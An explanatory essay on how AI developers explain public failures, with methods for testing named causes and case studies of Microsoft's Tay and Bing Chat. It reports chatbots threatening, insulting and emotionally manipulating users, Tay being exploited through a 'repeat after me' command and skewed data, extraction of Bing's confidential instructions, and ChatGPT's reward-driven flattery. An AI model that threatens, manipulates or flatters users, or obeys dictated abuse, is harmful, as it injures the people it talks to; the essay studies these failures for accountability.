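# How AI developers have explained public misbehavior by their systems, from Tay to 2026

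## What a postmortem is and how a named cause can be tested

When an AI system misbehaves in public, the company that built it usually publishes an explanation. Microsoft did so in March 2016, after its Twitter chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of launch. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were explaining how their agents came to attack real computer systems. Engineers call such an explanation a postmortem, a written account of what happened in a failure, why it happened, and what will change. Its central part is the named cause, which is the cause the developer itself puts forward.

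Developers differ in how far back they trace the cause of a failure. Microsoft attributed Tay's messages in 2016 to "a coordinated attack" by a group of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes an update that made ChatGPT flatter people to a change in "reward signals", the scores that steer a model during training. Both explanations may be correct, but the attack was something outsiders did to the product, while the reward signals were part of how the company made it. Neither phrase alone explains why the company released the system in that condition, though OpenAI discusses that decision later in the same document.

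### From air crashes to software outages

Air accident investigation is the strictest model for a postmortem. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, makes the state where a crash happens responsible for investigating it. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish a final one within 12 months. The manufacturer's home country may send a representative, but the manufacturer does not write the report.

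Software companies adapted the idea to outages, but they have the people who run the service write the report themselves. In *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, Google asks for a record of the incident, its impact, what staff did to contain it, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up work. Google expects a postmortem after any serious event, such as visible downtime or lost data. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough. Most of the report's readers are colleagues.

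Google wants these reports to be "blameless", a practice it traces to healthcare and avionics. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then looks for the reason that information was wrong or missing. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on the blog Kitchen Soap by John Allspaw, an engineer who worked at the online marketplace, gives a practical reason for this approach. Engineers who expect punishment keep quiet about the details, so managers lose sight of how the work is really done and the same failure happens again. People are still accountable under a blameless approach. At Etsy, the person who made the mistake gives a full account of it and helps to prevent the next one.

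AI developers have borrowed the form for public use. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, said OpenAI's account of the flattery reminded him of "a good outage postmortem". But the readers now include customers, journalists, regulators and possibly a court. The company is also describing its own conduct, and nobody has the role that Annex 13 gives the investigating state. Blamelessness is meant to protect junior engineers from their managers, but when it is applied to a whole company, it can protect the managers from blame by outsiders.

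### The trouble with a single root cause

Safety researchers also object to the phrase "root cause" itself. In *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, Dekker (2017) argues that accidents have no root cause, because they result from several factors that are each necessary but sufficient only together. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* use the term "root cause seduction" for the temptation to believe in one. That belief gives investigators an illusion of control. They fix a symptom, usually an operator's slip or a technical fault, but not the process behind it, which goes on to produce another symptom.

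The slides analyze the crash of Comair flight 5191, which tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, one too short for the aircraft. Nothing on the plane had failed. The crew taxied to runway 26 instead of 22, did not check the runway heading against the compass, and chatted for 40 seconds when the rules forbade it. Paul Nelson, himself a Comair pilot, looks beyond these errors, where an investigator could have stopped. The taxi route no longer matched the crew's airport chart, and although the airport had faxed a notice to Comair, the airline's flight papers did not include it. A single controller, short of sleep, was covering both tower and radar, and the overtime budget was too small to make up for the understaffing. Comair was also in bankruptcy and demanding large wage concessions. Pilots talked about this a great deal, and Nelson gives it as the reason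 for the cockpit conversation.

The analysis is persuasive, but the same slides say that almost every accident involves operator error, flawed management decisions, design flaws, a poor safety culture and regulatory gaps, so listing these factors does little to explain any particular accident. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a comparison of investigation reports in mental healthcare, criticizes root cause analysis for treating messy events as a linear chain of cause and effect, but acknowledges a shortage of robust evidence that systems-based methods give more rigorous results. An investigator who finds that an airline was bankrupt, or that an AI company was in a hurry, still has to show that this made a difference in the case at hand.

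### Five layers of cause

A useful first step is to separate the different kinds of factor behind an incident. In an invented case, a furniture shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries. A customer whose sofa is three weeks late swears at it, and the chatbot calls him an idiot. He posts a screenshot, a newspaper reports on it, and the shop has to explain what happened.

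| Layer | What it is | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that set off the misbehavior | The customer swore at the chatbot |
| Susceptibility | The property of the system that let the trigger have its effect | The supplier had trained the model to match a customer's tone |
| Missed check | A test, review or monitor that could have caught the problem and did not | Staff tried 200 questions before launch, all of them polite |
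| Release decision | The choice to put the system before the public in that state, and the grounds for it | The manager knew that nobody had tried an angry complaint, and launched because the polite tests had gone well |
| Incentive | The commercial or other pressure behind the release decision | The shop wanted fewer phone calls before the Christmas rush |

The shop can truthfully name a cause at any of these layers, but each leads to a different remedy. "A customer provoked our chatbot with abusive language" is accurate, and it leads to a filter for swear words. If the shop names the tone training, the supplier has to retrain the model, which would also stop it from answering sarcasm with sarcasm. If the shop names the missed check, the remedy is a batch of angry test questions. If it names the manager's decision, it needs somebody with the authority to delay a launch. The last three remedies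 prevent failures that the swear-word filter would miss, but they are more embarrassing to announce.

Some facts belong to two layers. If an engineer edits the chatbot's instructions on Monday and the insults begin on Tuesday, the edit is the trigger and the new wording is the susceptibility. The useful question is then usually who could make the edit and who was supposed to review it.

### How a developer trains and instructs a chatbot

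A chatbot can become susceptible to misbehavior at several points in its making. The chatbots from Bing Chat (2023) onward run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to make these predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing, including abuse.

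OpenAI describes two further steps, in their usual order, that turn the base model into an assistant. The first, fine-tuning, is more training on a much smaller set of examples, in this case ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer's software rates them and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which at OpenAI cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written principles, and whether users like it.

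The relative weights of the signals matter as much as the choice of signals. In the simplest case, the total score is a weighted sum, so adding a signal reduces the influence of the old ones even if nobody changes them. Suppose the shop's supplier adds a signal for customer ratings, and customers like a chatbot that talks the way they do. Training will then push the model toward matching their tone, though no one at the supplier asked for that.

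After training, the developer still steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages, such as "You are a polite assistant for a furniture shop." An engineer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and users normally never see it. The system prompt shares the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, with the conversation so far and any documents or search results the software has fetched. In an ordinary chat, the trained model stays fixed while the text in the context window grows, so the fiftieth answer can differ a good deal in character from the first.

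Developers also test new versions on real users. In an A/B test, they give two versions to different groups and compare the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of usage. Such a test detects only problems that affect what it measures. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the chat still counts as a success if the customer enjoyed it and hasn't yet discovered the error.

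### The counterfactual test

Accident investigators have a standard test for whether a factor made a difference. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a textbook chapter on that method, describes the test using two events, A and B, that both happened. If B would not have happened without A, with everything else the same, then A is a necessary causal factor in B. If B would or could still have happened, A is not a necessary causal factor.

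*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of a handbook on failures in high-technology systems, uses counterfactual reasoning to separate causal factors from the other circumstances of an incident. It applies this test to a Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 and hit an earth bank, killing a pilot and a passenger. The pilot would almost certainly not have struck the cockpit interior with such force if the aircraft had not hit the bank, so the collision with the bank passes the test. Earlier causes on the chapter's list include 20 knots of extra speed, water on the runway, and a design that held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for nine seconds because the plane had touched down too lightly. The test doesn't limit the number of factors that can pass, which is Dekker's point again, but it does exclude circumstances without which the incident would still have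 happened.

An investigator can test a named cause of an AI system's behavior by removing it to see whether the behavior stops, or by adding it to another system to see whether the behavior starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition, which covers both tests. Under this definition, an event *e* depends causally on an event *c* if *e* would occur were *c* to occur, and would not occur were *c* not to occur. When both events have already happened, the first condition is automatically true, so an accident inquiry learns only from the second, which removal tests. Adding the cause is informative only in a fresh system, where the outcome is still open.

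The supplier could rerun the conversation a hundred times with the swearing and a hundred times without it. Repetition matters because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose the chatbot insults the customer 30 times in the first batch and twice in the second. Under Lewis's definition, which he extended to cover chance, *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. The swearing meets that definition. Now suppose the supplier keeps the swearing but removes the tone training, and the insults drop to zero. The tone training meets the definition too, and removing factors can't by itself show which of the two matters more.

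Adding each suspected cause to another chatbot separates them better. If the supplier sends the same swearing to a rival's chatbot and gets polite answers, swearing alone was not enough to cause the insults. If the rival's model then goes through the tone training and starts insulting people who swear, that is strong evidence that the training caused the behavior.

The removal form can miss a real cause when a backup cause would have produced the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins, one of whom fires while the other, seeing this, holds back. If the first had not fired, the second would have killed the victim anyway, so a simple removal test would rule out the shot that actually killed him. Similarly, if the shop's system prompt also told the model to mirror the customer's mood, removing the tone training might change nothing, and the supplier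 would wrongly conclude that the training was harmless. The adding form can also fail when the cause works only in combination with something the second system lacks.

Who can run the test depends partly on the suspected cause. Deleting a sentence from a system prompt and replaying a conversation takes little effort, but removing a reward signal means repeating part of the training, with data and settings that usually only the developer has. Outsiders can try triggers on a live product if the developer hasn't already replaced it. Rolling back to the previous version is less precise than removing a single suspected cause, because it undoes every change since that version. If the behavior stops, the developer can conclude that something in the update was responsible, but not which part.

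A missed check is an absence, and Lewis came to accept that absences can be causes, as when a gardener kills plants by failing to water them. Investigators can test this cause fairly easily by running the missing check on the version that the company released and seeing whether it raises an alarm. Nobody can rerun a release decision or an incentive in a laboratory, so the evidence for those causes has to come from memos, dates, testimony and comparison with companies that waited.

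### What companies tend to say, and what an omission shows

Research on crisis communication can help predict which layer a company will name. William Benoit's theory of image repair, from the 1990s, sorts accused organizations' responses into five groups: denial, which includes blaming somebody else; evading responsibility, for instance by pleading accident or provocation; making the offense look smaller; promising corrective action; and apologizing. Timothy Coombs sorts crises by how much responsibility the public assigns to the organization. In a victim crisis, such as product tampering, the organization is a target and people blame it little. An accidental crisis, such as a technical fault, brings somewhat more blame. In a preventable crisis, the organization knowingly took a risk or broke a rule, and people blame it heavily.

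On this view, an AI developer will prefer to talk about triggers and technical faults. The company is a victim if outside attackers caused the episode. The episode is an accident if a fault in training caused it, and preventable if the company launched the system despite a warning. The company can apologize and list fixes in any of these cases. Prahl and Goh (2021) examined 23 AI failures, along with the companies' statements and the press coverage, and found that several strategies from the existing frameworks can also be effective for AI failures.

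A statement that fits the prediction is still weak evidence of spin, since a company that really had been attacked would also name the attack. The categories are also part of professional training. *A Simulation Exercise on Tackling AI-triggered Crisis* (Sun, Jin and Zhao, 2025) describes a class in which public relations students apply crisis communication theories to a scenario based on an AI scandal at Sports Illustrated. Some of what looks like evasion in a corporate statement may therefore come from the writer's training.

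The same caution applies to what a company leaves out. The company may not know more yet, as when OpenAI published its explanation a week after the update and called it an "early assessment". A company may also know more but be unable to disclose it, because the details would help attackers, expose users' data or bear on a lawsuit. Or it may know more and prefer not to say. The published text can look the same in all three cases.

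Hospital investigations give some idea of how much an account can leave out even when no press office is involved. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, read 300 Australian investigations of patient-safety incidents at the highest level of harm. By their classification, 47% of the contributing factors concerned the people involved rather than equipment, organization or the wider system, and 23% of the investigations identified no contributing factor at all. They rated 43% of the recommendations as weak, meaning the kind that rely on training or on sharing the lessons. The researchers point to limited resources, investigators' training and problems of method. The comparison is imperfect because hospitals also have to consider their reputations and possible lawsuits, but it suggests that investigations ordinarily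 produce shallow accounts. Showing that a developer withheld something on purpose requires dated evidence from outside the account, such as an internal warning or a test result that the company already had when it published.

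## 2016: Microsoft blames a coordinated attack for Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States and presented it as both entertainment and research into how people talk. The company's pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), promised, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

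Tay's first tweet was "hellooooooo world!!!" Within hours it was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and calling for genocide. It also insulted Zoe Quinn, a video game designer often targeted by the online harassment campaign Gamergate. According to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets. The company took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. Tay's last tweet began "c u soon humans need sleep now". By then the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute.

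Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on once, on March 30, while working on it. The chatbot tweeted about smoking marijuana in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to about 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

### From "as it learns" to "a coordinated attack"

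Microsoft's explanation changed twice in two days. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces the first version, an email that didn't mention an attack. Microsoft wrote that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and reflect how some people were talking to it. In another email on Thursday, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". By Friday, Microsoft was calling that effort an attack. The company may have learned more overnight, but its explanation also shifted emphasis from how the system worked to what outsiders had done to it.

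On Friday, Microsoft gave its version of events in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), a blog post by Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research. Lee apologized for the tweets, then explained Tay's origins. Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which he said some 40 million people were using. Its success had led the company to wonder whether a similar bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment".

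Lee next said that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He gave no numbers and didn't say which kinds of abuse the team had tried. He said the stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Tests with that aim check whether the user enjoys the chat, so a racist tweet could pass if the user wanted one.

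Lee named the cause in one sentence, writing that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He added that no company can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that getting AI right means testing it with many people, often in public.

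In a short post two days after the launch, Lee named the attack as the trigger, conceded that Tay was susceptible to it, and admitted to a missed check. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the state of the art was higher, but gave the company credit for owning its mistake. Lee accepted responsibility only for failing to foresee the attack, not for deciding to put Tay on Twitter, which he called the "logical place" to reach a large group of users.

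### What Tay repeated and what it composed

Lee didn't identify the vulnerability, but users and reporters had already found a likely one. If someone told Tay "repeat after me", it would post whatever they typed next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows a user trying to draw Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues, but posted the remark when the user gave the command. Whatever kept Tay off the subject in ordinary conversation did not apply to dictated text. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. The game had a similar weakness, and users sent it pictures of Hitler.

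Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on Wednesday on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users like to bait mainstream targets. They goaded Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours and got some laughs. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by chance, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* counts 315 replies in a /pol/ thread about Tay and more than 15 screenshots of conversations.

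Lee's account fits the dictated tweets well, since users did share a method that exploited one specific weakness. It is harder to establish how much of the damage came about this way. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer says he analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the offensive ones were "almost always" dictated. He thinks the public got a different impression because users took screenshots of only the last step, which made Tay's reply look spontaneous. The Verge, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, also found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed, but that some of the weirder ones came unprompted. Nobody outside Microsoft can now do a proper count, because the company deleted nearly all the offensive tweets and, as Gizmodo warned at the time, some of the surviving screenshots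 might be fakes.

The best-known reply that Tay composed itself came in a fairly dull conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay also gave an MIT Technology Review reporter a crude reply about Taylor Swift and rape after she said she doubted it could summarize a Wikipedia entry. Neither person had dictated the reply. A coordinated attack explains these replies only if the attackers had already changed how Tay talked to everyone else.

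Microsoft never confirmed whether users had taught Tay to make offensive statements unprompted, though many accounts take it for granted. Microsoft and the research organization MITRE announced a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The catalogue grew into a reference work called ATLAS. Its entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB copies, classes the episode as an attack on the bot's data. According to the entry, users skewed the data with the "repeat after me" command, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent people. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) gives an example that would fit this account. A user told Tay that Jews had "prolly" carried out the September 11 attacks, and soon afterwards Tay tweeted the claim as a fact.

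Thomas at first believed this too, writing that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and that Tay later reused it. He withdrew the claim the same day because he had searched for cases of reuse and found none. He then took the Gervais reply for an ordinary error by a program that links words without understanding them. IEEE Spectrum, in an article that the AI Incident Database also carries, cites the same reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, but the reply alone isn't enough to establish which reading is right.

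Both explanations fit what outsiders know of Tay's design. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe XiaoIce and Tay as programs that store recorded conversations, search them for possible answers and rank the results. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay took in users' text by "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words", and he was reluctant to call this learning. A program of this kind could pick up a slur from a user on Wednesday afternoon, or months earlier from the public data that Microsoft built it on. Microsoft said that its developers had cleaned and filtered that data, as the blogger Neville Hobson noted, but the blogger Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, argues that Tay was toxic before its public release. If he is right, the attackers did not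 cause the Gervais reply.

Microsoft could have tested whether the day's conversations changed Tay by putting the Gervais question a few hundred times to the version it launched on Wednesday morning and to the version it switched off. Similar rates of offensive answers would have meant that the conversations had made little difference. Lee reported no such comparison.

The origin of the command is also uncertain. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had reused rules from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot, because he found both "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a published set of ALICE rules. He thought the command was a leftover that ordinary quality control should have removed. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and Thomas admitted he had no access to the code.

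### Tay without the attackers

If nobody on 4chan had heard of Tay, most of Wednesday's dictated tweets would probably not have appeared, so the attack was a cause of them. But anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay, the site already had a reputation for harassment, and the user who found the command did so by accident. Without the 4chan users, somebody else would very likely have found the command within days and used it the same way.

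Tay's misbehavior may not have required a group, either. Thomas quotes the owner of a hobby chatbot that turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. The owner traced the change in the logs to one vitriolic person. This is only an anecdote, but in it a bot that learned from strangers went wrong without any coordination.

Removing the command would have made more difference, because even the most hostile users could not then have dictated a tweet. The hours before 16:50 on Wednesday are close to a test of this, because hostile users were already active but didn't yet know the command. By Thomas's reading, they did Tay little harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a bot that was gradually learning from abuse would also have got worse toward evening.

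XiaoIce, by contrast, had a similar design but different users. Neff and Nagy point out that functionally similar code became "a racist sociopath" in the United States and behaved well in China, and BuzzFeed News adds that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without a similar incident. So the design was probably not enough to cause Tay's misbehavior without hostile users. But Microsoft could not choose Twitter's users, only whether to release Tay to them and how Tay would respond. The attack triggered the misbehavior, and the design made Tay susceptible to it. A developer that treats the attack as the whole cause can do little to prevent another one.

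Much of the press nevertheless attributed Tay's behavior to the attack. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) classified 56 stories from 13 Spanish- and English-language news sites. Of these, 40% blamed Twitter users and 17% blamed Microsoft, while a third described an orchestrated attack. Only 12% identified the people the tweets insulted, such as Jews, black people and women, as the ones harmed. The paper concludes that the media repeated Microsoft's version, though some reporters could have reached it independently because the 4chan threads were public. Blaming users did Microsoft little harm, and xAI later tried the same explanation for its chatbot Grok.

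### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen it

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that the failure was foreseeable even if the particular attack was not. They reason that an ordinary program's code is fixed at release, so its developers can test it beforehand and can usually trace an error afterwards. A program that learns from the public keeps changing after release, and its developers know they cannot predict what it will become. The three conclude that these developers should expect behavior they haven't anticipated and limit the damage in advance. They had written in 2008 that ignorance of how such a program will eventually behave is no excuse, and is itself an ethical lapse.

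They conclude from this that Microsoft should have controlled what went into Tay at first and experimented with volunteers, much as a university's ethics board would have required. It should also have had people checking the output, especially in the first 24 hours. If staff had read Tay's replies before they went out, the public would have seen none of the abuse, and the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding.

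If each tweet took six seconds to review, Microsoft would have needed ten people working at any one time to check 100 tweets a minute before they were posted, and Tay would have answered more slowly. Hammond listed a few cheaper measures that others had already proposed, including a list of forbidden terms and a rule that Tay could not use newly learned material in public. He doubted that any of them addressed the root problem, which he thought was that Tay had no idea what it was saying. They might still have stopped most of the offensive tweets.

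The argument depends on Tay having learned its behavior, but the dictated tweets may have involved no learning. If Thomas is right that "repeat after me" was a fixed rule, it did the same thing every time, and the theory about unpredictable software doesn't apply to the worst tweets. That makes Microsoft's position worse, because ordinary testing can catch a fixed rule. A tester would only have had to type the command followed by a slur. Microsoft missed this test, and Tay failed it when users in effect ran it on the released version on Wednesday afternoon.

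Lee replied that developers "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". This is hard to dispute as a general statement, and Neff and Nagy's work gives it some support. They read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main reactions, neither of which Microsoft had intended. Some people saw Tay as a victim that mirrored the worst of humanity, while others saw a threat out of science fiction. Neff and Nagy conclude that a bot's behavior depends partly on what its users imagine it to be, and a study with recruited participants will not easily reproduce that. Their evidence is about how users perceived Tay, not how it became offensive, which they were not trying to explain. They also object to Lee's emphasis on the attackers, which they think reflects a common view that technology only goes wrong when people misuse it.

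The general danger was familiar by 2016, even if hindsight makes the right test look more obvious than it was. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study that found people inclined to dominate and insult the chatbots they talked to. The Washington Post's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* (2016) describes how researchers fed the slang website Urban Dictionary to IBM's Watson and then had to remove it because of the swearing. Fortune noted that SmarterChild, a popular chatbot from around 2000, had also repeated users' statements back to them. Microsoft had foreseen part of the problem, since Tay gave safe, canned answers about certain subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police in 2014. Lee's general point explains why some abuse will always get through, but not why this abuse did.

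### What Lee left out

The most obvious omission is the vulnerability itself. The Washington Post noted at once that Lee "did not specify" what Microsoft had overlooked. He may have withheld it because his team was still working on a fix and a description might have helped other attackers. Secrecy about the "repeat after me" command had little value by Friday, since the instructions had been on 4chan for two days and several news outlets had described it. But Thomas suspected that Tay contained other commands of the same kind, which would have given Microsoft a reason to say little. Miller and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the developers knew of the weakness before the launch. No dated document has surfaced to show that they did.

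Lee also didn't say who decided the filters were good enough, or by what standard. He described the release decision only by saying that the team "got comfortable with how Tay was interacting with users" and then wanted to invite more people. He presumably knew who had approved the launch, and naming a standard would not have helped an attacker.

Lee also didn't explain why Microsoft let a program that anyone could influence post publicly under its name without anyone reading the tweets first. Some staff were evidently watching at some point. The Washington Post noticed that Tay had earlier seemed to support Gamergate but began answering questions about it with nearly identical lines in favor of equality, and suspected that Tay's editors had stepped in. Thomas thought the same lines came from a rule written to frustrate trolls. Miller and colleagues couldn't tell from Lee's post how closely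 Microsoft was monitoring Tay, or whether the company acted because of the tweets or because of the outcry over them.

Lee also offered XiaoIce's popularity as background to Tay, but popularity does not show that a design can withstand abuse. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites reporting that young Chinese users turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you". They also talked to it on networks that Neff and Nagy describe as less public than Twitter. People who confide in a chatbot have little reason to trick it into insulting strangers, and on a less public network they would have a smaller audience if they did. Lee's phrase about a radically different culture shows that Microsoft knew the setting would change, but the company treated the effect of that change as something to find out after the launch.

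## 2023: Microsoft blames long sessions for Bing Chat

Seven years after Tay, Microsoft released another chatbot that abused people. On February 7, 2023, it announced a new version of its search engine Bing with a chat feature called Bing Chat. The feature was built on technology from OpenAI, a company in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. GeekWire reported that Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, called Bing and a matching web browser "the next generation of search and browsing".

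Microsoft released Bing Chat more cautiously than Tay, as a limited preview with a waitlist and a required login. Only the user saw the chatbot's replies, so the public learned of its behavior from screenshots, and within a week testers were posting many of them. Bing Chat argued with people, insulted them and sometimes threatened them. It often called itself Sydney, the code name its developers had used.

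### Short quarrels and a two-hour conversation

One tester asked Bing Chat for showings of *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because it was still 2022. When the tester objected, it called them "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023). The chatbot also suggested that the tester's phone might have a virus. The published screenshots show about a dozen messages from the tester.

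Marvin von Hagen, a German student, tweeted Bing Chat's confidential instructions, then introduced himself to the chatbot and asked for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web, found the tweet, called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and asked him not to hack it again. In his screenshots, this exchange comes at the very start of the conversation. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes a harsher warning, in which the chatbot told a user who had tweeted about such a hack that it could "ruin your chances of getting a job or a degree".

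The best-known conversation was much longer. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, chatted with Bing for about two hours on the evening of February 14. He had already seen other people's screenshots, he told The Ringer (2023), and the transcript ran to about 10,000 words. In *Bing's A.I. Chat*, Roose wrote that the chatbot declared its love for him and expressed destructive urges and a wish to be human. Fortune reported that it also told him his spouse didn't love him.

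### The first-week post

Microsoft published its explanation the next evening, hours before Roose's article appeared. The unsigned post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, is mostly about search. Microsoft wrote that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, that live sports scores needed work, and that some people wanted the chatbot to book flights.

Microsoft addressed the hostile replies in the part about chat. It wrote that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of line with "our designed tone". It gave two reasons: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone in which people addressed it. The company was considering a tool for restarting a chat and finer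 control for users. It added that the problem took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't encounter it.

Microsoft described more of the system's own weaknesses here than Lee did in the post on Tay. Besides naming long sessions and provocation as triggers, it volunteered within eight days of launch that the chatbot was susceptible to confusion and mirroring. It also thanked the testers who had pushed the chatbot hardest, including those who had chatted for two hours, whereas in 2016 it had accused users of an attack. But Microsoft did not apologize in the post or give any examples, so a reader who had missed the screenshots would not have learned from it that Bing Chat had threatened anyone.

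The 71% figure is weak evidence of how serious the problem was. It covers the AI-powered answers in general, and a thumbs-up for a good recipe has no bearing on how the chatbot treats someone who contradicts it. GeekWire's reporter, who used the product every day, found the figure consistent with his experience and thought coverage of the outbursts risked obscuring a real advance. He may well have been right about the product, but a search engine that answers most questions well can still threaten a few of its users.

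### Why a long conversation can change a model

Microsoft's first reason is plausible given how the software worked. In *The new Bing*, an April 2023 account of its safety work, Microsoft listed what the model received before each reply: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a system prompt, which Microsoft called a metaprompt. As a conversation grows, the system prompt makes up less of the text the model is continuing and the model's own earlier replies make up more, so one sulky answer makes another more likely.

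Later experiments support the general idea that models can do worse over many turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a math problem into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so it came mainly from spreading the instructions over several turns. The models tended to guess an answer too early and then stick to it.

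The quarrel over *Avatar* looks like an extreme case of this, since the chatbot settled on the wrong year and kept defending it when corrected. But Laban and colleagues found the drop even in conversations of two turns, far below Microsoft's threshold of 15 questions. They also measured wrong answers rather than rudeness, so their findings may not explain why the chatbot was rude.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model keeps to its assigned character. They gave two chatbots different system prompts, let them talk to each other and checked along the way whether they still followed their instructions. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both from Bing Chat's era, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attribute this to the model giving less and less weight to the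 system prompt as the dialogue grows, which is close to what Microsoft suggested.

The subject of the conversation seems to matter too. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found a pattern of activity in three openly available models that corresponds to the usual helpful-assistant character, and tracked it through simulated conversations. The models stayed in character while helping with code or writing, but drifted when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature. A user's latest message predicted well how far the next reply would be from the assistant character.

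Roose's conversation combined length with that kind of subject. This evidence suggests that two hours of questions about recipes would have been much less likely to end in a declaration of love. Language models do have trouble with long conversations, and OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in them. But none of these experiments used Bing Chat, and they leave Microsoft's explanation incomplete, because they don't show why a model that has lost track of its instructions would become hostile rather than just vague or dull.

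### Hostility without a long session

The short quarrels are the most direct evidence that session length was not the whole cause. If the screenshots are complete, von Hagen's chat had barely begun, and the argument over *Avatar* ended before the fifteenth question. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) cites another case, from The Washington Post, in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user who had asked several questions turned out to be a journalist. Screenshots can be cropped or faked, but these closely resemble one another, even in their repetitive phrasing.

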